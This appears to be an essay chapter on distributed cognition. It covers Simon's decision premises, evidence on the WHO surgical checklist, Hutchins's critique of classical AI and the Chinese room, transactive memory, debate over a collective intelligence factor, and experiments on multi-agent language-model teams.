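Simon explained in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that dividing up decisions helps because nobody can consider every option or foresee every consequence. He treats a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises about facts and about what is worth doing. An organization can settle many of these premises for each member, which leaves a problem small enough for one person to handle.

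A hypothetical city helps tenants by paying their rent, up to a ceiling that depends on household size, minus 30 percent of the household's income. A woman with two children applies. She earns $1,800 a month and pays $1,150 in rent. On the form, she enters who lives with her, what she earns and what she pays. There is no box for her worry that her employer may cut her hours, so nobody who handles the claim will hear about it.

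A clerk compares the woman's answers with her pay slips, her lease and the children's birth certificates, and initials each one. A second clerk looks up the ceiling of $1,100 for three people, subtracts $540 and gets an allowance of $560 a month. A supervisor approves it, another office sends the money, and the papers go into a file. If the woman reports a new job six months later, a clerk who has never heard of her can open the file, change one number and redo the calculation.

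The second clerk only had to read a table and subtract. But the $560 also depends on the city council's view of how much tenants should contribute, a survey of local rents used to set the ceilings, and the first clerk's work on the documents. These are premises in Simon's sense, and the clerk can use them without being able to produce any of them. The pilot with the speed card is in much the same position. A simple program could do this clerk's part, though it would depend just as much on the council, the survey and the documents.

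Mistakes get through the same way they did at Melbourne. Suppose the first clerk records one child instead of two, and the ceiling for two people is $900. The allowance comes to $360, which leaves the family $200 short every month. A supervisor who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. The woman knows how many children she has, but she can spot the error only if the letter gives the household size along with the amount. The MD-80 card helps in the same way by showing the weight next to the speeds. If she appeals, the senior official has to check the birth certificates again, because the error is in the clerk's entry. Weber's route of appeal lets the office learn facts that are missing from its file or recorded there incorrectly.

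Some claims don't fit the form. If one of the children spends half of every week with their father, the household might count as two people or three, and the table has no row in between. Somebody has to interpret the rule, and may write the answer down for the next clerk. A capable AI system could probably suggest a sensible interpretation, but whether the claimant and the courts would have to accept it depends on the system's authority, however good the suggestion is.

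### What surgical checklists do by themselves

It is hard to measure how much written procedures contribute to the competence of a cockpit or an office, because the procedures have usually been in use for years. Surgery is an exception, because researchers could compare the same hospitals before and after they adopted the 19-item checklist that the World Health Organization introduced in 2008.

The team goes through the list aloud at three points: before the anesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. A surgeon would already be familiar with most of the steps. The team confirms who the patient is, where they will operate, whether the patient has allergies, and whether the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour. Everyone gives their name and role. At the end, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

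Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent (about 56 patients) to 0.8 percent (about 32), and major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce changes that large. But the researchers didn't assign the checklist at random, because staff in the same hospital would have picked up the new habits from each other. Other improvements during the study could therefore have contributed to the results.

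Besides adopting the checklist, the hospitals changed how their staff worked. All eight began requiring formal team briefings before operations, which none had held before. Three also encouraged staff to give antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Across all eight, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent. At one of the poorer hospitals, it rose from 30 to 96 percent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, so the checklist plausibly saved lives there.

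At another hospital, 94 percent of patients already received all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked, and the same share did afterward. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better conversation within the team might explain the drop, as might luck or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know that someone is studying them. The results were about the same whether or not an observer was in the room, which counts against the simplest version of the Hawthorne explanation, but the staff knew about the study either way.

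A much larger test followed when the government of Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for patient differences, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds to a 3 percent increase, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it did not cut deaths nearly in half.

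Ontario's operations may have been too safe for a list to make much difference. About 61 percent of the patients went home the same day, and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. In the earlier study, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries also didn't fall significantly, going from 0.9 to 0.6 percent. But low risk may not be the whole explanation, because even among Ontario patients who stayed in the hospital, deaths only fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, which again could be chance.

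Another possibility is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the list in 99 or 100 percent of operations, but they were reporting on themselves, and the province required no formal team training. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39 percent of operations, and deaths fell only among the patients in those operations. That result is hard to interpret, since a team may skip items because a patient is in danger.

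Adding team training to a surgical checklist doesn't reliably improve outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, includes an American program with 6,935 patients that added team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but the overall death rate was 0.9 percent before and 1.0 percent after. These studies suggest that a checklist can help a good deal where staff have been leaving out an important step, such as timely antibiotics, and using the list gets them to do it. It probably helps much less where a team already takes those steps or doesn't really use the list.

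## Hutchins's critique of classical AI and the dispute over whether systems think

In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues that early AI research credited the individual with abilities that belong to a larger system. In *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a UC San Diego course guide, he writes that mainstream cognitive science assumed a sociocultural system has the same cognitive properties as the people in it, which led researchers to put symbols inside the head. An office, for example, can work out a family's rent allowance even though the clerk who does the subtraction could not produce most of the figures behind it. Crediting that clerk with the whole office's knowledge would be the same kind of mistake.

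### Thinking as symbol processing

Hutchins was criticizing *classical AI*, which modeled thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules and dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell called its central claim the *physical symbol system hypothesis*. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, define a symbol as a physical pattern that can stand for something, such as an object, an action or another symbol. The pattern may be electromagnetic, as in a computer, or perhaps an arrangement of neurons. A physical symbol system can compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. It also stores patterns in memory, builds larger structures from them, creates new patterns from sensory input, and turns some patterns into movements.

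According to the hypothesis, the ability to do these things is sufficient for intelligent behavior, so a computer with the right program can be intelligent, and also necessary, so people must be symbol systems too. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *A Classical Architecture for Cognition* explains that classical researchers confidently put brains in the same class as digital computers, though they didn't expect the two to have the same internal design.

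Many classical AI researchers thought the mind was a *production system*, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Such rules are easy to write for the Palau's crew. If a bearing comes over the intercom, the recorder writes it in the log and says it aloud. If the recorder says a bearing, the plotter sets it on the hoey. Hutchins accepts this description of the crew, but he objects to assuming that the inside of one sailor's head works the same way.

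### How the symbols got into the head

Hutchins's argument begins with the origin of the computer model. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), the English mathematician Alan Turing wanted to state exactly what it means to calculate by following rules. He pictured a person working on paper divided into squares. The person looks at a few symbols at a time, writes or erases one, and moves to another square, and is always in one of a limited number of states of mind. Turing then described an imaginary machine that does the same on a tape.

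The person may have to contribute very little. To add one to 399, for example, they start at the right-hand digit. If the digit is a 9, they write 0 and move one square to the left. Otherwise, they replace it with the next digit up and stop. The number on the paper changes from 399 to 390, then 300, then 400. Somebody who can't count past nine could follow these rules to add one to a fifty-digit number without knowing they were doing addition. As with long multiplication on paper, the person, rules and paper together can do a calculation that the person can't do alone.

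Turing then described this arrangement so abstractly that the person could drop out, leaving a set of rules for changing symbols that a machine can carry out. Hutchins accepts that this was a great discovery, but he thinks classical AI misread it. The machine reproduces what a person, a written notation and a set of rules accomplish together. When researchers made the machine their model of the mind, they moved the whole arrangement inside the head. They reduced the eyes and hands, which had done much of the work, to input and output devices. Hutchins concludes that a physical symbol system is a model of a sociocultural system with the human being removed.

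Blomberg explains in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that Hutchins thinks symbol manipulation literally describes what happens in some groups with their tools and only metaphorically describes an individual mind. This reverses the usual view, and Latour, in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, thought it set Hutchins's book apart. Other critics had complained that AI left out the body, emotion and society, but they had conceded that it modeled formal reasoning well, which Hutchins did not concede.

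The argument is weaker than it may look, because the origin of a model doesn't determine what the model is true of. An engineer might invent a pump after watching people bail out a boat, and the heart could still be a pump. Similarly, Turing could have started from pencil and paper and still described how brains work. Hutchins can fairly claim that success at a paper calculation gives no evidence that the same steps happen inside the person doing it. *Situated Action*, Clancey's (1993) reply to Vera and Simon, quotes Newell himself calling it "a hypothesis" that his notion of symbols covered the ones people use every day. Clancey rejects the hypothesis and, like Hutchins, calls the confusion of inner and outer symbols a category error.

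People also learn to do in their heads what they once did with objects. Hutchins describes Japanese schoolchildren who use the left hand as a calendar. They memorize an order for touching the thumb to the segments of three fingers, attach month names to them, and can then work out dates. Latour quotes him as saying that symbols seem to be "in the world first and only later in the head." A symbolic model might therefore suit an adult carrying out a well-learned procedure but be a poor guide to what the brain did before it learned such procedures.

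But not everything in the head can have come from outside in this way. In notes on the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that recognizing faces, for example, makes no sense as an external process. He adds that a child needs a good deal of internal equipment just to form a relationship with another person and start learning from them.

### Hutchins in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had attacked classical AI from another direction in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment, in which an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside send in more symbols, which he doesn't know are questions. By following the book, he sends back good answers without understanding any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer, like the man,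 has only rules for handling symbols by their shapes, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

Searle's critics often give the *systems reply*, which says that the man doesn't understand Chinese but is only part of a larger system that does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and do all the steps in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

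Hutchins treats the room as a small sociocultural system and concludes only that it and the man have different abilities, since the room can answer questions in Chinese and the man can't. This would be true even if nothing in the room understood Chinese, so Hutchins can use the example without taking a side on whether programs understand. Searle's answer to the systems reply doesn't affect this point either. A man who memorized the whole book would gain a new ability, much as the children did with their finger calendar, and one could still ask whether he understood what he was saying.

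The literary scholar Katherine Hayles goes further in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009). She defends the view that the whole room "knows" Chinese, at least in its behavior. She also counts the rule book, the basket and even the slot in the door as "cognizers," since the slot takes in characters and passes them on. But a mailbox would then qualify too, and it's hard to see what we learn about something by calling it cognitive. Her more useful criticism is that Searle's man corresponds only to a computer's processor, while a computer also has memory and stored data. The quality of the answers depends nearly entirely on the rule book, and whoever wrote it presumably knew Chinese.

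### Objections from symbol theorists and sociologists

Two years before Hutchins's book appeared, Vera and Simon criticized *situated action*, a group of views on which people mostly respond directly to their surroundings and seldom rely on plans or internal symbols. They argued that nobody had described an intelligent system without at least rudimentary internal representations. A canoeist entering rapids, for instance, has a rough route in mind, abandons it to avoid a rock, and then tries to get back to it. They thought a symbolic model could handle both the planning and the reaction to the rock.

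Vera and Simon think such models can handle social life too. A program called KEKADA simulated several months of experiments by the biochemist Hans Krebs, treating them as the work of one scientist, though a doctoral student had worked with him. Vera and Simon say a program could instead represent a whole group, either by simulating how the members pass knowledge to each other or, more simply, by treating everything they know as one shared memory.

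This is a good reply to anyone who thinks symbols can't describe social or improvised activity, but a weaker one to Hutchins, who agrees that they describe groups well and doubts that they describe what goes on in one person's head. Vera and Simon also apply the word "symbol" very widely, to the information in DNA and the activation of a neuron, so we learn less about the brain from being told that it is a symbol system.

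Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a 1998 review, makes what seems to me a more damaging objection: Hutchins's own findings fit the orthodox theory.

 

Each sailor could be an ordinary symbol processor whose surroundings include other sailors. The best way to divide the work would then depend on what each sailor finds easy or hard, which is what Simon's kind of psychology studies. Shalizi also considers the chart an external representation belonging to the quartermaster, not an internal one belonging to the ship. He finds nothing in the book that looks like a representation no single person could hold. Brains differ in this respect, because nobody can assign an idea to one particular neuron.

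The sociologist Graham Button objects for nearly the opposite reason. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, considers Hutchins's account of navigation excellent but rejects his call for cognitive science to take over the study of social life. Hutchins faults cognitive science for its picture of the mind, yet he keeps the idea of computation and applies it to the whole crew. Button thinks the computational model was itself the mistake. Sociologists already had explanations of how people coordinate their work, such as shared norms, and Button thinks one could delete the cognitive vocabulary from Hutchins's descriptions without losing anything.

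Much of the fix cycle can probably be understood as sailors doing their jobs. But following representations from one medium to the next explains some things that a list of roles and norms would miss. At Melbourne, the pilots compared two sets of takeoff speeds and found that they matched. The match was worthless because both sets came from the same mistyped weight, which one can see only by tracing them back. This supports the method, though one could use it just as well without calling the cockpit a mind.

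### Whether the crew itself thinks

Philosophers have mostly argued about that last step. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that being coupled to a process doesn't make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up and in turn affects the room's temperature, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, a navigator's thinking may depend on the chart at every moment without any of it taking place on the paper. Blomberg reports that Adams and Aizawa regard distributed cognition as a theory of "naturally occurring computation" and think that, as a matter of fact, cognition occurs only in brains.

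Hutchins decides where a system ends by looking for places where the exchange of information drops off steeply, and he doesn't expect them to coincide with anybody's skin. Blomberg points out that this test doesn't support treating the navigation team as a single system. The line between the sailors at the alidades and the bridge carries little more than the names of landmarks and a few digits, so there is a steep drop within the team. By this test, a sailor with his alidade might be one system and the people around the chart table another.

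Blomberg concludes that Hutchins must also claim that a crew with its equipment can be an agent of some kind. To make sense of this claim, Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might count as an agent if it computed with representations that none of its members has as a representation of their own. The Palau's crew seems to fail this test, since somebody reads or draws every bearing and line. The black hole collaboration might pass, because nobody looks through its visibilities one at a time, but one astronomer with a computer might pass for the same reason.

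The philosopher Ronald Giere offers a compromise, which Blomberg also describes. Because "cognition" is mainly a specialist's word, researchers may define it to include any system that produces knowledge, but Giere would keep the everyday words "knowing" and "remembering" for people. The crew and its instruments would then be a cognitive system because they keep producing position fixes, but only the plotter and perhaps one or two others would know where the ship is.

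Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that only individuals think, it can still be true that crews compute and that a group's results depend on how its members share the work. Adams, Aizawa and the philosopher Robert Rupert, another critic, can all accept that crews compute. Rupert proposes instead that thinking stays in the head but depends very heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on outside props. On that view, a crew that lost its charts would be just as badly off as if the charts were part of its thinking.

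Hutchins's warning about misplaced credit also still holds. Latour quotes him as saying that people who look for ability only inside individual minds will mistake a difference in technology for a difference in intelligence. Traditional Micronesian navigators cross the open ocean without charts. They track their progress by how islands line up with the stars and the sun, and imagine an island where no real one is available. A US Navy crew is better than they are at navigating on paper, partly because it inherited its charts.

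We would have to stop saying that the crew itself notices or remembers things as a person does. This affects very little about AI's need for organization, since a wrong number spreads in the same way whether or not a cockpit has a mind.

Latour raises a more important limit of the evidence, one that a traditional psychologist might point out. The sailors were applying knowledge that others had already produced, and the scientists and mapmakers behind the charts, such as Galileo and Mercator, may have done their thinking in their own heads. Latour replies that historians of science have found much the same pattern in discovery, and that "laboratories think, communities discover." He may be right, but observing a crew plot bearings can't establish how discoveries are made.

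### Language models and the records of a culture

Hutchins's critique doesn't apply directly to today's language models. Classical AI researchers wrote symbols and rules into their programs, whereas a language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its developers don't have to assume that people think in sentences. But the text it learns from consists of the sort of artifacts Hutchins studied, including manuals, forms, logs and arguments that people wrote for each other.

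Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans build on this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that we should compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered, and stop thinking of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, but people don't regard it as an agent. On this view, someone who asks a model how to fix a ship's position is drawing on the condensed knowledge of generations of navigators.

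If the man in the Chinese room were running a language model, nobody would have to write the rule book, because training extracts something like it from what Chinese speakers have written. The man's contribution would also shrink to almost nothing. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps for each word or piece of a word, so at one step per second he would spend more than 6,000 years on the first one. Whatever ability the room has must come from the weights, and through them from the people who wrote the text.

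A model isn't necessarily limited to repeating what its culture already knows, because where an ability came from doesn't fix how far it reaches. A quartermaster learns from manuals and other people, and can then bring a ship into a harbor that none of those people ever saw. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which can reward methods that nobody wrote down. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, though it needed the rules, which people had invented. "Cultural technology" is a fair description of where language models get much of their knowledge and how people often use them. Finding out what a particular model can do requires testing it on problems whose answers aren't in the records.

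Records also have gaps. In his introduction to *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins complains that anthropologists who relied on language studied what people can say about what they know and lost sight of skill. His own fieldwork has many examples of what records can miss, such as the lines navigators sketched in the air and the help sailors gave each other outside their official roles. A model trained only on the manuals would learn the official version of the work. Recordings of people at work could fill some of the gaps, as they did for Hutchins.

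His critique also implies, though he didn't emphasize it, that if a computer is a model of a sociocultural system with the people taken out, it may be able to do such a system's work without them. De Prony's bottom group of calculators and the second clerk in the rent office are easy cases, because their jobs already consisted of applying written rules to written symbols. Vera and Simon's shortcut of treating a group's knowledge as one shared memory suggests the same conclusion, since it has one program do what several scientists did.

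How far this applies depends on how much of an institution's work is of that kind. Hutchins notes that the computing elements in a navigation team are people, who can't be described entirely in computational terms, and that rank and other social facts affect whom they talk to and how. He also describes the crew as a flexible tissue that keeps information moving when something goes wrong. If a program had followed only the Palau's written procedures, nobody would have turned the hoey a few degrees and wondered about deviation. A more capable AI system might do that itself, but it would need more than the formal operations that Turing abstracted from the mathematician at the desk.

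## How teams keep track of who knows what

The plotter on the Palau could make sense of a strange bearing partly because he had once done the job of the sailor who reported it. In many teams, people have never done each other's jobs, and they have to find the right person before they can use what that person knows. They rely on what the psychologist Daniel Wegner called *transactive memory*, which is the division of knowledge among a group's members, together with their knowledge of who knows what. Much of the early work on it was about couples.

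Suppose Ben pays the bills in his household. When a letter about the house insurance arrives, his wife Ana hands it to him without reading past the letterhead. Later a pipe bursts, and she asks him whether they are covered. For this to work, Ana had to learn that Ben handles the insurance, give him the letter, and get the answer from him when she needed it. She knows almost nothing about the policy, but she can use it about as well as if she knew it well, as long as Ben is around and has read the letter.

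In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) compare such a couple to computers that each have their own memory and keep a directory of what the others store. People first guess who knows what from traits such as age and sex. They refine these guesses when someone agrees to take on a subject, as Ben did with the bills, or reveals an interest in it. They also notice who had access to the information. For example, whoever took the call about Saturday's party probably knows the address.

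A directory can also cause trouble. If Ana starts opening the insurance letters herself without telling Ben, they may both read some letters and neglect others because each expects the other to deal with them.

### Couples and radio builders

To test the idea, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired the other students with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair had to memorize items from 64 sentences on seven subjects, including food, history and television. The partners couldn't talk while they studied, but they expected to be scored as a pair. In some pairs, the researchers also assigned each partner certain subjects to remember. Everyone then spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle before working alone to write down the items they could recall. An item counted toward the pair's score if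 either partner recalled it.

When nobody assigned the subjects, couples recalled 31.4 items on average and pairs of strangers recalled 27.6. With assigned subjects, the strangers recalled 30.1 but the couples only 23.8, probably because the couples already had their own division of labor and the assigned one interfered with it. Couples agreed on who was the expert in 5.5 of the seven subjects, while strangers, who had to guess, agreed on 4.0 and chance would give 3.5. The couples' advantage without assignments was small and only just statistically significant, so their lower recall with assignments is better evidence of an existing division of labor. The experiment tested only how pairs divide up learning. Everyone wrote their answers alone, so nobody could ask their partner for a missing item.

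Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. People who had trained in a group kept the same partners, and people who had trained alone joined a new group. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

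Everybody had learned to build the radio, so the new groups mainly lacked experience of each other. That experience might have helped just by making people more comfortable together. The researchers therefore checked videotapes of the groups for three signs of transactive memory: members remembering different parts of the procedure, working together smoothly and trusting each other's knowledge of radios. They concluded that these signs largely accounted for the advantage of training together. This conclusion is less secure than the experimental result, because a group whose radio is going well will probably look smooth and trusting anyway. But a review by Lewis and Herndon (2011) found that later studies in laboratories and workplaces had consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

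### What team members need to know in common

Team members can divide up some knowledge, but they need to have some in common. A surgeon and a nurse know different things, but the nurse can have the next instrument ready only if both have a similar idea of how the operation will go. Psychologists call this common understanding of the task and of each other's roles a *shared mental model*. They took up the idea after noticing that expert teams can often coordinate without talking.

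*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of transactive memory, shared mental models and similar ideas, which it calls team cognition. After correction for unreliable measurement, team cognition had a correlation of .38 with performance, which means the two share about 14 percent of their variation (.38 squared). The correlation was .44 when performance was rated by a person and .31 when it was measured objectively, which may be because raters give teams credit for looking well organized.

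Teams with good transactive memory may also get on better and plan more, which might be why they perform better. To account for this, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared how much of the variation in performance could be explained with and without team cognition. Cohesion and members' behavior toward each other explained 11.6 percent, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent, a modest increase. However, many of the studies measured team cognition by asking members whether they knew each other's expertise, and members may say yes because their team has been doing well.

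In an earlier meta-analysis, transactive memory was more strongly related to performance (.44) than shared mental models were (.32). But the order reversed when *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork: a continuation* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies, so it isn't clear which matters more. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), concludes that team cognition matters most when a team lacks other support, such as good leadership, a clear structure or suitable technology. This fits the case of airline pilots, who can land an airplane with someone they have just met because the manual sets out who does what. It also suggests that AI agents may not need to practice together if their software keeps an accurate list of which agent has read which files.

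### Whether groups have a general intelligence

A team that builds radios well might be bad at planning a budget. The *collective intelligence factor*, or *c*, is a statistical factor said to capture a group's general ability across tasks. The idea comes from intelligence testing, where the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers call the common factor behind these scores *g*, for general intelligence.

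Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether some groups do better than others across different kinds of task. They put 120 people into 40 groups of three and gave each group five tasks: brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, judging a moral problem, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of .28. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could account for such correlations. The first factor explained 43 percent of the variation, and the second explained 18 percent.

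These percentages are easy to misread. If $k$ tasks all have the same correlation $r$ with each other, the first factor's initial share of the variation is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Five tasks with a correlation of .28 would give 42 percent, close to the 43 percent that Woolley and colleagues found. Five uncorrelated tasks would still give 20 percent. The 43 percent therefore indicates moderate correlations, and doesn't mean that a general ability accounts for nearly half of how well a group does.

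*c* also predicted how well groups did on a new task, a game of checkers against a computer at the end of the session. A group's *c* correlated .52 with its checkers score, while its members' average intelligence correlated only .18, which could easily be chance. A second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. Again *c* predicted how well the groups did, and average intelligence didn't. Intelligence did predict how well people did when they worked on the design task alone.

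Across the two studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (.15) and with that of the smartest member (.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict *c*.

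The eyes test seems to measure more than skill at reading faces. Engel and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that it predicted *c* equally well in groups that communicated only online. These findings are all correlations, so they don't show that forcing people to take equal turns would make a group smarter.

#### What a general factor would show

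Suppose each group's score on a task were just the average of what its members would have scored alone. If people's individual scores on two tasks correlate at .28, the averages for randomly formed groups will also tend to correlate at .28, because averaging reduces the shared and unshared variation by the same proportion. A factor analysis would then find a *c* factor as large as the one Woolley and colleagues found, even though working together had no effect on the scores.

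A general factor shows that some groups do better than others fairly consistently. To show that the ability belongs to the group, researchers also have to rule out the members' own abilities as the explanation. The weak correlation with members' intelligence is important evidence for this, but it isn't quite enough, because skill at judging emotions, typing speed and willingness to make an effort are also traits of individuals. How a group shares out its speaking turns is a better candidate for a property of the group, since it depends on who else is in the group.

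The factor also does not show that groups do better than their members would alone, because it only compares groups with each other. If bad coordination lowered every group's score by ten points on every task, the correlations would stay the same. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* (2022) therefore treats *synergy*, in which a team outperforms its members, as a separate line of research.

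#### The dispute over the evidence

The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta repeated the experiment in three studies with 312 people. They found a general factor of about the usual size, but concluded that the members' individual intelligence explained most of it. They estimated that individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups (quoted in Rowe, Hattie and Munro's *High-performing teams*, 2024). That corresponds to a correlation of about .9, compared with .15 in the original studies. Different tests and samples may explain part of this very large gap. Bates and Gupta also found no benefit from having more women or more equal speaking turns.

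Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, examined data from six samples and questioned whether there is a general factor, *c*, at all. They objected that some tasks are too weakly related to *c*. In the original data from 40 groups of three, *c* correlated .86 with the visual puzzles and .80 with typing, but only .38 with brainstorming and .42 with moral judgment. They also argued that effort and individual ability may have inflated the correlations, since a group that makes little effort will do badly at everything.

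Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) reply in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Crede and Howardson misinterpreted the evidence about the tasks and that the data don't support the explanation based on effort and ability. They agree that researchers need better measures of collective intelligence.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports a worrying pattern: every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to replicate the finding of a collective intelligence factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Barlow titled one of the independent studies *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*. That study used only three tasks, so the first factor would have explained at least 33 percent of the variation even if the tasks had nothing in common. The 42 percent it did explain is therefore weaker evidence of a replication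 than it appears. In a more recent study of 85 students, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted the scores better than one.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester combined data from 857 groups and found that *c* had a correlation of .26 with performance on separate tasks. Average IQ had a correlation of only .06 in the studies that measured it, but earlier meta-analyses covering a much wider range of research on groups put it at .28, so *c* may not be the better predictor. Rowe and colleagues also estimate that around 80 percent of the *c* studies were too small to detect these relationships reliably.

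*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis so far, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It reports strong support for a general factor, *c*, that predicts performance on other tasks. The way a group collaborated was the best predictor of its *c*, followed by the members' skill and the group's composition. Individual skill therefore had a clear role, unlike in the 2010 study. The analysis is large enough to make small samples less of a concern, but it is not fully independent of the earlier work because Woolley and Malone are among the authors.

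Groups probably differ somewhat consistently across tasks, at least the short laboratory tasks in these studies. Researchers haven't settled how much of that consistency comes from the way members work together and how much from the members themselves.

#### Testing groups of AI agents

AI agents could help answer this question because a researcher can give the same model the same puzzle alone and in a group, with no memory of the other attempt, and repeat the comparison with hundreds of differently composed groups. The same comparison isn't possible with people, because they would remember the puzzle from their first attempt.

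Researchers have started to measure the collective intelligence of AI agents, but apparently none has yet published a factor analysis of AI groups' scores. *Superminds Test* (2026) comes closest. It gives a whole society of agents structured tasks instead of judging it by how much its members interact. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes simulations with 100 agents on a social network. In one task, all the agents know eight facts that favor the worse of two candidates, while the facts that favor the better one are scattered among them. This tests whether a group can pool its knowledge, but looking for a general factor requires scores on many tasks.

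An analysis of collective intelligence in teams of language models has to account for the members' individual abilities first. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tests for single language models, the first component explained 39 percent of the variation and was strongly related to model size. Teams of larger models would probably do better on all kinds of tasks even if they only averaged their answers, which would produce a *c* factor without any teamwork.

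### When AI teams know who the expert is

Transactive memory is easier to test in AI teams, because the researcher can decide what each agent knows and can give the team a directory of who knows what. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using several exercises psychologists had used on people. In one, the team imagines it has crash-landed on the moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they would be. The score is the total number of places by which the team's ranking differs from NASA's, so lower is better and a random order would score about 75.

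Each team had four agents. The researchers gave one of them the experts' reasoning about every item. The agents first gave their own opinions, then discussed the problem for four rounds, and decided the final answer by majority vote. Some of the teams learned who the expert was. Their instructions said to start from the expert's complete ranking, to change it only for a clear reason, and to avoid averaging. *Lost at Sea* is a similar exercise set on a yacht, and *Student Body President* asks the team to rank four candidates. The average errors were:

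| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made little difference in the two survival exercises. The problem came from mixing an expert with three agents who knew less, not from discussion itself, since four experts did about as well together as one did alone.

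Transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because members compromised instead of deferring. In one discussion about the moon, some agents wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent said that both sides had a point and suggested eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams did worse the more their members compromised like this and better the more they deferred to the expert. The pattern on the third task was similar but weaker, and could be due to chance. Larger teams also fell further behind the expert than smaller ones did.

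In transactive memory terms, these teams had an accurate directory and the expert answered when asked, but the others gave the answer too little weight. Giving it enough weight requires the trust in each other's knowledge that the radio researchers looked for on their videotapes. That trust was essential under the voting rule because the expert had only one vote in four and could determine the result only by persuading the others.

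The result differed when the researchers split the knowledge among the agents. In one version of *Student Body President*, each agent had private information about one candidate. Telling the team who knew about whom cut the average error from 5.0 to 3.8. A single agent with all the information had an average error of 2.6. A directory may help more when only one member knows about each subject, because there is less to argue over. But the improvements were much smaller when the researchers split the knowledge in the survival exercises, so this is only a guess.

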